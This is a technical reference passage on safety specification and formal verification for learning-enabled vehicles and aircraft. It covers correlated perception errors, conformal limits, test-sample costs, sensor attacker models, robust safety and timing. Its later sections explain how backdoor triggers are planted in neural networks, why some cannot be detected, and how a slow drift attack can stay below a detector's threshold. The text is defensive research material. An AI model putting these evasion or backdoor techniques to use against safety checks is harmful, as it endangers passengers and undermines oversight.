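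Consecutive frames are not independent because they show almost the same scene. If a network misses a lorry because the lorry's white side looks like the sky, it will probably miss it again in the next frame, a twentieth of a second later. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, compares two causes of error when a car locates an oncoming vehicle. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent between frames, but not errors caused by the vehicle's reflective surface, since the surface is the same in every frame. Its method therefore uses a separate formula for each condition to get from single-frame errors to sequences of errors.

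Perception errors can persist for many frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that reported a nonexistent object about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. If each frame had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the probability of 39 consecutive errors would be 10⁻¹¹⁷. The duration of errors also matters more for safety than their frequency. In tests of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, and that the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

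Software that processes the network's output can compensate for short runs of missed detections. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program keeps track of a stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the error rate used above, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻⁴² if the misses were independent, but 10⁻³ if they always occurred together, because the tracker would then make no difference.

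So the specification should limit the length of a gap in detection instead of the error rate per frame. For the braking car, it might require that in at least 99.999% of approaches, the network never loses an obstacle within 40 metres for more than 0.2 seconds. Testers can measure this directly, without assuming anything about how the frames are related.

Failures also cluster in particular situations. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a method for deciding when to brake. In simulated conflicts with a vehicle ahead, it failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, about 1 in 1,900. The failures occurred during slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, when both of the method's danger measures stayed below their thresholds until contact. A car in a traffic jam makes such approaches often, so its failure rate would be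 much higher than the average.

### A network as a table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated a system's failure probability from its network's error rates. They studied TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and replaced the camera and the network with a table. To fill the table, they ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true state. This is the part for the aircraft's heading:

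| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five ranges of position. Each step of the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, then the controller chooses a direction and the aircraft moves. The size of the model does not depend on the size of the network. The program PRISM then calculates two probabilities specified in PCTL: that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway, and that it eventually turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line.

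The paper shows the results as graphs, but it also prints the whole model, so readers can work out short runs by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. Almost all the risk comes from one sequence of errors:

| True state | Effect of the wrong estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the line, straight | The controller steers right | 26.6% |
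| Right of the line, turned right | The controller does not correct | 19.9% |
| Far right, turned right | The controller does not correct | 17.2% |

Multiplying the three gives about 0.9%. Leaving on the left is about 160 times less likely, because the network recognises a left turn far more reliably than a right turn. The network's overall accuracy of 70% for the heading does not show this difference. The probability of turning too far within three moves is about 1.7%.

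Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the network's internal values resemble those seen in earlier errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network was more accurate on these, at 76% for the heading. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. With the guard, the two probabilities for three moves fall to about 0.4% and 0.8%.

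These figures depend on the 11,108 images being representative and on conditions not changing. The model also draws every estimate afresh, so it treats errors in successive pictures of the same state as independent, and it treats the guard's rejections the same way. In the model, ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but a low sun that causes the first rejection may well cause the other nine.

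The percentages are estimates from a limited number of images, so the researchers used a second program, FACT, which calculates an interval for the final probability. FACT could handle only three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 29 in less than a tenth of a second.

Another weakness of such tables is that each row covers a range of states. Suppose a detector finds 99% of obstacles at 30 metres but only 90% at 40. A single figure of 95% for the whole range would be too optimistic for an obstacle at 40 metres. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an interval of probabilities, wide enough to cover both this variation and the uncertainty from limited data. The program then calculates the lowest probability of safety that any values in the intervals allow. The paper proves that, with high probability, this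 result does not overstate the system's safety. In the experiments, the method never overstated safety, while simpler methods sometimes did. One experiment tested an emergency braking system with the YOLO11 detector in a driving simulator.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates an error limit from test data without assuming any particular distribution of errors. For the braking car it works like this:

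1. Make a number of test approaches, N, while measuring the true distance with an accurate instrument.
2. For each approach, record the largest amount by which the network overestimated the distance. This number is the score of the approach.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the permitted failure probability α, and calculate (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Take the score at this place in the sorted list as the limit.

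With 99 approaches and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th-lowest score. Suppose it is 1.8 metres. The next approach's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places among these scores, so the probability that it is no higher than the limit is at least 95%. If the software subtracts 1.8 metres from each reading, the proof for the braking car applies to the next approach with at least 95% probability.

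This reasoning requires the approaches to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent approaches under the same distribution of conditions are exchangeable. If the tests took place in summer and the next approach is in snow, the new score is likely to be near the top of the list, and the 95% figure no longer applies. Changing the control software can have the same effect, because the car then approaches obstacles differently and the camera records different images.

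Each frame depends on the one before, so single frames from one approach are not exchangeable with frames from another. The score in step 2 therefore covers a whole approach. The alternative is to calculate a limit for each of the 34 readings and divide α among them. The error in each reading may then exceed its limit with a probability of only 0.15%, and calculating such limits requires at least 679 approaches. With one score per approach, 19 approaches are enough, although the limit is then the largest error in any of them.

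The 95% is an average over both conditions and possible sets of test approaches. The limit might hold in every approach by day but only half of those at dusk. An unlucky set of 99 test approaches could also easily give a limit that holds in only 92% of future approaches.

### Limits that depend on the state

A single limit has to cover the situations where the network is least accurate. If the camera's error is usually below 1 metre at short range but reaches 4 metres at long range, a limit of 4 metres makes the car keep too large a gap in slow traffic. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced limits that depend on the system's state, and Geng and colleagues extended the method later that year.

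They divide the possible states into regions. In each approach, every region the car passes through gets its own score, the largest error while the car was there. For the braking car, the result might be:

| True distance | Limit on the error | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 metres | 1 metre | 1% |
| 30 to 80 metres | 4 metres | 4% |

The probability that the error exceeds its limit anywhere during an approach is at most the sum, 5%. This holds even if errors in the two regions tend to occur together. Geng and colleagues use a search program to choose the borders of the regions and to share out the 5%. A region with large errors gets a bigger share, since this lowers its limit considerably. (An engineer who uses test runs to choose the regions should calculate the final limits from new ones. Otherwise the limits may fit the old runs too well.)

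A reachability tool then uses these limits to calculate a set of states, and the real system stays within that set with a probability of at least 95%. When the reachable states overlap several regions, the tool has to follow each case separately, and the number of cases grows quickly. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases, which makes the result less precise but keeps the calculation manageable. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor. In both tests, the reachable sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method whose limits depend on time.

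Such limits can supply the uncertainty entry in a network's interface specification, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out.

### What the evidence costs

An engineer who claims a failure rate below p has to rule out that the true rate is p or higher and the tests merely went well. If the rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so

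n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by p:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,700. The trials must also be independent, so 2,995 frames from one drive do not count as 2,995 trials. For the braking car, one trial is one approach to an obstacle. Showing that the car meets its requirement of 10⁻⁵ per approach takes about 300,000 approaches without a collision, and these must be repeated if the network is retrained.

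In the TaxiNet table, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft turned left led to the estimate "right". By the same formula, this result only supports the claim that the rate of this error is below about 0.14%.

Conformal prediction needs only 999 test approaches to set a limit that holds with a probability of 99.9%, but that probability is an average over possible sets of test approaches. To be 95% confident that the limit from one particular set holds in 99.9% of future approaches, the engineer again needs 2,995 test approaches.

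Under certification guidance for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Aircraft manufacturers instead calculate such rates from the design. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Learned components may not fail independently, as with the five frames. Two networks trained on similar photographs may both miss the same lorry, and in the worst case the second fails whenever the first does, so the rate stays at 10⁻⁵.

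### Whether this is a guarantee

Researchers disagree about what to call these results. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees for such systems. They consider a deterministic guarantee, which excludes failure altogether, infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They aim instead to show, with confidence of more than 1 − δ, that the error rate is at most ε. They call this a statistical guarantee and acknowledge that it is weaker than a deterministic one. The 2,995 trials support a statement of this kind, with ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%.

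Bensalem and colleagues expect to reach the guarantee by adding a monitor, since a network alone fails too easily. The monitor groups past inputs into boxes according to the network's internal values, and accepts a new input only if it falls into a box where the network has usually been right. One calculation puts an upper bound on the error rate within each box, and another on how often the monitor wrongly places an input inside the boxes. The researchers leave combining the two calculations to future work, so the paper does not establish the guarantee.

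Geng and colleagues call their results safety guarantees. One argument for the term is that the result is a theorem. Another is that deterministic proofs also depend on assumptions. For example, the proof for the braking car assumes that the brakes achieve 6 m/s².

The objection is that exchangeability is harder to check than braking power. A car can measure rain and temperature, but it cannot measure whether today's images come from the same distribution as the test images. Even when every assumption is true, the statistical result permits a collision in a certain share of approaches, and a driver would not call it a guarantee if that share were 5%. The deterministic proof excludes a collision if its assumptions are true.

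The word "guarantee" is therefore misleading in a specification unless the specification gives the numbers and conditions alongside it. For the braking car, a complete statement would be: "With 95% confidence, this version of the network overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, if obstacles, roads and weather occur as often as in the test drives." The last condition excludes attacks, because attackers deliberately choose cases that were rare in the test drives.

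## Specifying malicious behaviour

Failure rates measured in test drives do not apply to attacks. Suppose a certain pattern on a lorry misleads the network. Testers might meet it once in a million approaches, but an attacker can put it on every lorry. A specification therefore has to cover attacks separately, which is difficult because an attack can leave the same record as an accident.

In an earlier example, a car drove into a parked lorry because its software received a distance of 200 metres. Several events could have produced that trace:

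| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A damaged connection left the reading stuck at 200 |
| Poor network | The network mistook the lorry's white side for the sky |
| Attack on the sensor | Somebody replaced the reading |
| Attack on the network | Somebody trained the network to overlook vehicles with a certain sticker |

If the trace contains only distances, speeds and commands, all four runs are identical, so no STL formula over these variables can distinguish the two attacks from the other two runs.

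Some security research accepts this limit. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches control software for "cyber-kinetic vulnerabilities", defined as sequences of branches through the program for which some physical behaviour violates an STL formula. The braking car chooses between two branches in each control cycle, so a full stop of 34 cycles has about 17 billion possible sequences. The tool groups the sequences, discards the groups it can prove safe and searches the rest. The definition does not mention an attacker, so such a vulnerability may be an ordinary programming error that nobody could exploit.

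Seshia points out that there is also no standard definition of an attacker. He and his colleagues describe an attack on a network by stating which changes to the input are valid, how large they may be, and what the attacker wants to achieve. In perturbation robustness, for example, the attacker wants any wrong answer, while in the braking car example the attacker would want a distance that is too long. This description suits a single network with a single input, but a car has many sensors and an attack on it may last for several seconds. Researchers have therefore also included the attacker in models of the whole system.

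### The attacker as an arbitrary value

Xiang and colleagues represent an attack on any set of sensors in the way shown earlier for the distance sensor, by replacing each assignment to them with an arbitrary value. If the speed sensor is compromised, the control step of the braking car becomes

```
v_s := *; d_s := d_p; ((?ψ; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)); t := 0
```

The differential equations stay the same, because a false reading does not change the physics directly. The attacker can pick a new value in every cycle. If the value is always zero, the condition ψ allows the car to accelerate until the obstacle is 1.3 centimetres away, however fast the car is really moving.

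The program leaves out how the attacker reaches the sensor. A proof about it therefore also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The price is an attacker who may be stronger than any real one. An engineer can weaken the attacker by adding a test after the assignment:

```
v_s := *; ?(v_p − 1 ≤ v_s ≤ v_p + 1)
```

The same program describes a sensor with an error of up to 1 m/s, so the margin calculated earlier for that sensor also protects against the attacker.

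### Robust safety

Xiang and colleagues call a system robustly safe if the following holds: if the original system is safe, the attacked system is safe too. Every run of the original car is also a run of the attacked car, since the arbitrary value may happen to be the true one. An attack therefore can't make an unsafe car safe, which leaves three cases:

| Original car | Attacked car | Robustly safe |
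|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes |

The last row is the trivial case, the car with weak brakes mentioned at the start. Suppose its worn brakes achieve only 4 m/s², while the precondition still assumes 6. The precondition then allows the car to start 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, although it needs 50 metres to stop. Even with perfect readings, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If an attacker hides the obstacle, the car hits it at 20 m/s or more. The attack more than doubles the impact speed, but the car still counts as robustly safe.

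The definition is useful because it separates showing that a system is safe from showing that an attack doesn't affect its safety. For many systems nobody can prove safety, so engineers rely on tests. They may still be able to prove that a compromised sensor makes no difference to safety, in which case the test evidence also applies to the system under attack. A specification should state both requirements.

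To prove robust safety, Xiang and colleagues compare runs of the original program with runs of the attacked program. The two programs are equivalent for a set of variables if every run of one has a matching run of the other in which these variables have the same values at the start and after each control cycle. If the programs are equivalent for all variables in the precondition and the safety requirement, the system is robustly safe. The converse is false, because an attack may change how a car drives without causing a collision.

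### High-integrity state

A stricter requirement is that the attack must not influence certain chosen variables at all. Xiang and colleagues call these variables the high-integrity state, which is robust if the original and attacked programs are equivalent with respect to it. For the braking car, the high-integrity state might be the physical distance and speed, and the compromised sensor might be the cabin thermometer.

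The requirement resembles the hyperproperty about cabin temperature and braking from the start of this reference, but the hybrid program contains free choices, such as whether to brake or accelerate. The researchers therefore put two copies of the car into one program, one whose thermometer is correct and one whose thermometer can give any reading. Both copies make the same choices and drive for the same time. KeYmaera X then proves that their positions and speeds stay equal.

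They also examined a car in which the thermostat and the drive system share one communication line. A label marks each message as an acceleration or temperature command, and acceleration commands take priority. Here too they proved that a false temperature reading can't affect the car's motion. The proof depends on the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can change them.

Free choices in the model can also hide an attack. Suppose the attacker can only shorten the distance reading, and uses this to make the car brake on an empty road. The model permits braking at any time, so each attacked run matches a run in which the original car happened to brake. The car's speed is therefore robust by the definition, although the attacker can stop the car at will. To expose the attack, the engineer has to model the actual controller, for instance one that always accelerates when ψ holds. The attacked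 car then brakes where the original car could not, so the proof of robustness fails.

### Voting

A common protection against a compromised sensor is to install three. Xiang and colleagues add a vote to the model. Written for the speed of the braking car, it looks like this:

```
v_1 := v_p; v_2 := v_p; v_3 := v_p;
if (v_1 = v_2 ∨ v_1 = v_3) then v_s := v_1 else v_s := v_2
```

If the attacker controls only the first sensor, either its reading matches another sensor's and is therefore correct, or the program uses the second sensor. If the attacker controls the second or the third, the first still matches the remaining one. In every case v_s equals the true speed, so the car is robustly safe. The researchers proved the same for the wheel-speed sensors of an anti-lock braking system, where the wheel must keep turning while the car is moving fast. The proof allows only one compromised sensor,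 because two that report the same false value would outvote the third.

The vote also requires two readings to be exactly equal, which is rare with real sensors. Suppose the first sensor reads 20.0 m/s, the third reads 20.1, and the attacker sets the second to zero. No two readings match, so the program uses the attacker's value from the second sensor. Taking the median, as the earlier car with three distance sensors does, avoids this.

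Neither rule helps if one action changes several readings. Suppose three networks estimate the distance from the same camera image, and the developers trained them on the same photographs. Nothing in the formula for the vote shows this, so the engineer has to work out which readings each attacker can reach:

| What the attacker can change | Distance estimates that become arbitrary |
|---|---|
| The output of one network | One |
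| The training data of one network | One |
| The camera image | All three |
| The shared training data | All three |

In the last two rows, all three networks may report the same false distance, so the proof for one compromised sensor does not apply. Separate cameras may not help, because the networks' errors may still not be independent, and an attacker can look for a weakness they share. Replacing one network with a radar removes some of the shared weaknesses, but it does not restore the proof, because the two remaining networks can still outvote the radar.

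### The Boeing 737 MAX

Xiang and colleagues applied robust safety to a system that nobody had attacked, the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS pushes the nose down when the aircraft flies at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Each aircraft has two sensors for this angle, but in many of them MCAS used only one. In two fatal crashes, a failed sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

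The researchers did not model the flight dynamics, which are too complicated for current proof methods. Their program describes only how the two readings reach MCAS, and treats the aircraft's motion, the safety requirement and MCAS itself as unknowns. In the original design, MCAS receives whichever reading the program selects, so a compromised sensor can supply it with any angle, and the system is not robustly safe.

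Boeing's correction compares the two sensors' readings, and in the model, MCAS receives an angle of zero if they differ. Xiang and colleagues claim that the corrected system is robustly safe when an attacker compromises either sensor.

This claim is correct if at most one sensor is wrong at a time, whether because of a fault or an attack, but it doesn't cover a fault in one sensor combined with an attack on the other. The program they print already allows one of the two sensors to read anything, to represent a failure. By their definition, an attack on the other sensor makes its reading arbitrary too, and both may then show the same false angle.

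The result also does not show whether the corrected aircraft is safe. When the readings differ, MCAS no longer responds to a steep angle, so the aircraft has to be safe without that response. Flight tests or a model of the dynamics would have to show this separately.

The model doesn't specify why a sensor reading was replaced, so a designer can use one proof to cover both a failed sensor and a deliberate attack. However, an investigator can't use the same analysis to determine which of the two occurred.

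### Timing, tolerance and stealth

It is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a sensor for the whole journey, and whether an attack does any damage can depend on its timing. Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019) therefore add time to the attacker model in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)*. They group attacks into classes that list, for each sensor and actuator, the time steps in which the attacker may read it and those in which the attacker may change it. For the braking car, a class might allow changes to the distance reading in cycles 10 to 20 and no access to the brakes. An earlier version, *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016), also lists secured devices that no attacker can access.

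A system tolerates an attack if everything an observer can see of the attacked system could also have happened without the attack. The observer can see violations of the safety condition, a complete halt of the system, and messages such as alarms. If the attack causes observable behaviour that could not have happened without it, the system is vulnerable, and the definition also includes when the difference begins and ends. Lanotte and colleagues apply these definitions only to systems that are safe without an attack, so the trivial case of robust safety does not arise.

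Each class also has a most powerful attack. The researchers prove that a system which tolerates this attack tolerates every other attack in the class, so an engineer needs to check only that attack. They also measure how far an attack can push the system from its normal behaviour, and the most powerful attack gives an upper limit for the class. Such a measure would reflect the higher impact speed of the car with worn brakes, which robust safety does not capture.

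Their example is an engine with a cooling system. Without cooling, the engine warms by 0.6 to 1.4 degrees per time step. When the thermometer reads more than 10 degrees, the controller turns on the cooling for five steps. A detector then checks the temperature and raises an alarm if it is still above 10. The engine becomes unsafe after five steps in a row above 9.9 degrees, and it halts at 50. Two of the attacks they study change very little:

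| | Lost command | Repeated reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | One command to turn on the cooling | The temperature reading, which stays at an old value of 10 or less |
| Earliest unsafe state | 4 steps later | 5 steps later |
| Alarm | 1 step after the unsafe state | Never |
| Final result | The engine halts | The engine halts |

Losing the cooling command has no effect in the first eight steps, because the engine can't yet be warm enough to need cooling. After that, an attacker who picks a step without knowing the temperature has roughly a one in ten chance of picking one in which the command is sent. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether they can read the thermometer, as well as on what they can change.

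Lanotte and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it brings the system into an unsafe state or halts it without being detected. The repeated reading is stealthy because the detector only becomes active after a period of cooling, and this reading prevents cooling from starting. A better detector could check how much the reading rises when cooling is off. Even allowing for the thermometer's error of up to 0.1 degrees, the reading must then rise by at least 0.4 degrees per step, so a constant reading proves that something is wrong.

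In the notation used for the braking car, an attack is stealthy if it makes this formula true:

¬alarm U (d_p ≤ 0)

The formula describes a run in which the car reaches the obstacle without an alarm sounding first. It is slightly stricter on the detector than the definition by Lanotte and colleagues. Under it, even the lost command counts as stealthy, because the alarm comes one step too late. This is appropriate for a car, since an alarm after the collision doesn't help.

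A detector that checks each reading only against the previous one can miss a slow attack. Suppose the braking car raises an alarm when the change in distance differs by more than 0.2 metres from what its speed predicts for one cycle. The attacker can then add 0.2 metres to the error in every cycle without raising the alarm. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 3.2 seconds, or 32 cycles, to get from 100 metres to 36 metres from the obstacle, so the error can reach 6.4 metres. The software in the earlier example allows for an error of only 2 metres. The detector's specification therefore has to limit the total deviation as well as the deviation in each cycle.

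### A network with a hidden trigger

So far the attacker has interfered while the car is driving. An attacker can also corrupt the network before installation, by changing its training data or its trained parameters. The network then has a backdoor, which means it works normally until a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image.

Let f be the network, and let x ⊕ s be the image x with the pattern s on top of it. For the braking car, the attacker wants the answer "no obstacle". The simplest statement that there is no trigger is

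¬∃s. ∀x. f(x ⊕ s) = "no obstacle"

where x ranges over images that show an obstacle. This requirement is too weak, because a pattern that works on 99 images out of 100 does not violate it. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, therefore include a success rate θ. For every pattern s of a given size, they require

P( f(x ⊕ s) = "no obstacle" ) < θ

for an image x drawn at random from a chosen set.

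Under perturbation robustness, the attacker may make a different small change to each image. A trigger is one pattern used on all images, but it may completely change the pixels it covers. A network can therefore have no trigger of a given size and still fail on many individually altered images.

Pham and Sun's definition also keeps the pattern in the same position in every image. A sticker on the back of a lorry moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so an engineer would have to define x ⊕ s as a function of the scene. They say their method could handle some triggers like this, but they exclude patterns that an attacker tailors to each image.

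The method combines proof and sampling. A program picks small batches of images at random and, for each batch, tries to prove that no single pattern deceives the network on every image. Suppose θ is 90% and each batch has five images. A pattern with at least this success rate would deceive the network on all five with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a pattern exists, the proof can therefore succeed for at most 41% of batches on average. If it succeeds for a clearly higher share, no such pattern exists, apart from a small probability of error that the user chooses.

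In a worked example, a network with three hidden layers of ten nodes each recognised handwritten digits. With the digit 0 as the attacker's target, 95 batches were enough for a positive result. This is the smallest number that can give one under the example's settings, so every batch must have been free of a common trigger. The digit 2 needed 188 batches.

Pham and Sun verified most of the honestly trained networks in their experiments and found triggers in networks they had corrupted. They also found triggers with fairly high success rates in some networks that nobody had corrupted. So a trigger is a defect whatever its origin, and finding one does not prove somebody planted it.

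Small grey pictures of digits are very different from the images of a car's camera, but part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, as Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. To refute perturbation robustness, a tool has to find one bad image, and it can check a candidate by running the network once. To show that a trigger exists, it has to find a pattern and then establish that the pattern works on every image, which is itself a hard verification problem. Wurm proves that trigger detection belongs to a higher complexity class than robustness. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, a moderate number of robustness checks cannot replace the search for triggers.

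(The proof covers networks with the common ReLU activation, and patterns whose values come from a finite list. It concerns the hardest cases, so particular networks may be much easier.)

A related requirement, that a given part of the input has no influence on the output, is easier to check. It applies the idea of high-integrity state to a single network. Wurm shows that checking this requirement is exactly as hard as deciding whether two networks are equivalent, and that existing equivalence checkers can do it without modification.

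If the attacker can instead change the stored parameters after verification, the problem becomes harder still, even for a network whose nodes only add and multiply by constants. A manufacturer can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the car to compare the network file with a stored fingerprint each time it loads the file. This is an ordinary requirement for conventional software. It protects against later changes, but not against a network that was already corrupt when the fingerprint was taken.

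### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Wurm reports that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient program can distinguish the corrupted network from an honestly trained one. Their proof concerns networks that the attacker constructs in a particular way, while Wurm's result concerns the general problem, and neither result implies the other.

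The requirement still makes sense, since a network either has a backdoor or does not. But the theorem implies that any test for backdoors in networks of this kind must pass some corrupted networks, fail some honest ones, or take too long to run. A supplier's report that a scan found nothing is therefore weak evidence that a capable attacker has not inserted a backdoor.

Some proofs about networks from untrusted suppliers are still useful. The verified specification of the crosswind network covers every input in its range, so no hidden trigger can steer the car off the road, whoever trained the network. This proof is possible because the network is small and the specification fully describes what the network must not do. However, a backdoor could make the car weave, which the specification permits.

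Nobody has a complete specification against which to verify a camera network. The manufacturer can instead control who supplies the training data and who trains the network, or limit the damage with a separate sensor. The enforcer described earlier, which limits the car's speed using only radar, still works if the camera network is corrupt. In the model, the corrupt network is another sensor whose reading can take any value.

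### Harm

None of these definitions includes intention. In ordinary language, malice means causing harm on purpose. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and his co-authors have defined both harm and intention using causal models. A causal model has an equation for each variable, so we can change a variable's value and calculate what would have happened.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern defined harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, published in 2022. In simplified form, an action harms a person if both of these conditions hold:

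- The outcome is worse for the person than a stated default.
- Choosing this action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

In the example of the car whose honestly trained network overlooked the lorry, the default outcome is that the passenger arrives uninjured. If the run is recalculated with the correct distance in place of the network's output, the car brakes in time. The network's output therefore harmed the passenger, although no designer intended it. An attacker who had changed the same reading would have caused the same harm, so harm alone does not distinguish malicious from accidental behaviour.

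The verdict also depends on how the engineer describes the outcome. The car with worn brakes would have hit the obstacle even without the attack. If the outcome is "collision" or "no collision", the attack made no difference and so did no harm. If the outcome is the speed of impact, the attack harmed the passenger because it raised that speed from 9 to 20 m/s.

The choice of default can matter just as much. Suppose the dosing device from the earlier example gives a patient almost no antibiotic. The patient is worse off than with normal treatment, so the device did harm if that is the default, but not if the default is no treatment at all. The causal model can't determine which default is right, so the specification has to include one.

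### Intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), defines intention using three facts about the person who acts: which alternatives were available, how likely the person thought each outcome was, and how much the person valued it. An outcome was the purpose of an action if the person would have no reason to prefer that action were the outcome to happen exactly as often without it.

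Suppose two people each alter a car's distance reading. The attacker values a collision at 10 and expects one with a probability of 80%. The tester wants to measure how the car responds, values the measurement at 5, and would count a collision as a loss of 100, but thinks its probability is only 1%. For both, the effort costs 1, and both expect no collision if they leave the reading alone. Their expected values are:

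| Choice | Attacker | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the reading | 7 | 3 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it alone, but collisions happen as if altered | 8 | −1 |

If collisions happened anyway, the attacker would prefer to save the effort, since 8 is more than 7. The collision was therefore the attacker's purpose. The tester would still alter the reading, since 3 is more than −1, so the collision was not the tester's purpose, even if one occurs. (The full definition also handles several outcomes at once. To intend one particular outcome, the person must consider it possible and prefer it to the others.)

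The definition is hard to apply to the network that overlooked the lorry, because the network has no recorded beliefs about collisions and its developers only penalised wrong answers during training. If we treat a low penalty as what the network values, overlooking a lorry raises the penalty, so the network did not intend the collision. The developers did not intend it either, provided they trained the network to find lorries and expected it to do so. They may still have been careless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure for this, blameworthiness, which depends on how much a person could have reduced the probability of the outcome and how burdensome that would have been.

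Suppose instead that somebody had corrupted the training data so that the network would overlook this lorry. The network's output, the collision and the harm could all be the same, and the only difference would be the beliefs and aims of a person who may never have been near the car.

The two definitions therefore need different evidence. To establish harm, an investigator needs the recorded camera images, the exact version of the network and a model of the car to recalculate the run with a correct reading. A manufacturer can specify that the car must keep these records. To establish intention, the investigator needs to know what a particular person expected and wanted. Messages, payments or a pattern over many runs may show this. For example, the readings may have been false only when an obstacle was ahead, although a defective network could produce that pattern too.

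Nobody has evidence of intent when a manufacturer writes the specification. A requirement such as "no one may intentionally cause a collision" gives the engineers nothing to build or test. They can instead require that the car remain safe when named readings take arbitrary values, and leave the question of intent to the investigation after an accident.

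## Covering hardware, software and learned parts together

Even if engineers prove every part of the braking car's specification, the car can still hit the obstacle. Each proof describes one part of the car in its own mathematics and relies on assumptions about the rest:

| Part | Mathematics | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Differential equations | Commands arrive on time |
| Control software | Program steps that take no time | Readings are current and calculations are exact |
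| Network | A function on real numbers | The chip computes exactly this function |
| Chip | Clock cycles and bits | Stored bits do not change by themselves |

In a real car, all of these assumptions are slightly wrong. The engineer needs a limit on how wrong each one can be, and the rest of the car has to tolerate an error of that size.

### Timing

In the braking model of Xiang and colleagues, the software reads the distance and sets the acceleration at the same instant. A real network takes time to process an image, and meanwhile the car keeps following the old command.

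If the network needs the full control interval of 0.1 seconds, the engineer can model the delay by storing each new command in a variable c, which takes effect one cycle later:

```
ctrl  ≡  a := c; v_s := v_p; d_s := d_p; ((?ψ; c := A) ∪ (c := −B)); t := 0
```

The car must start with c = −B. When the software chooses to accelerate, the car may already be accelerating under the previous command, and it will then accelerate for another interval. The condition ψ must therefore allow for 0.2 seconds of acceleration, which raises the required distance at 20 m/s from 36.0 to 38.7 metres.

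A missed deadline has the same effect. If a computation does not finish in time and the car keeps its last command, one decision to accelerate lasts for 0.2 seconds. Delays and misses add up, as these required distances in metres show:

| Missed deadlines in a row | Computing takes no time | Computing takes 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 42.8 |

A hard deadline forbids all misses, which can be difficult to achieve when a network shares a processor with other programs. A soft deadline allows any number of misses, so a safety proof cannot rely on it. *SAW* (2020) presents a verification tool of the same name that uses a compromise, the weakly-hard constraint (m, K), which allows at most m misses in any K consecutive periods. The tool checks whether a nonlinear system stays safe for unlimited time under such a constraint.

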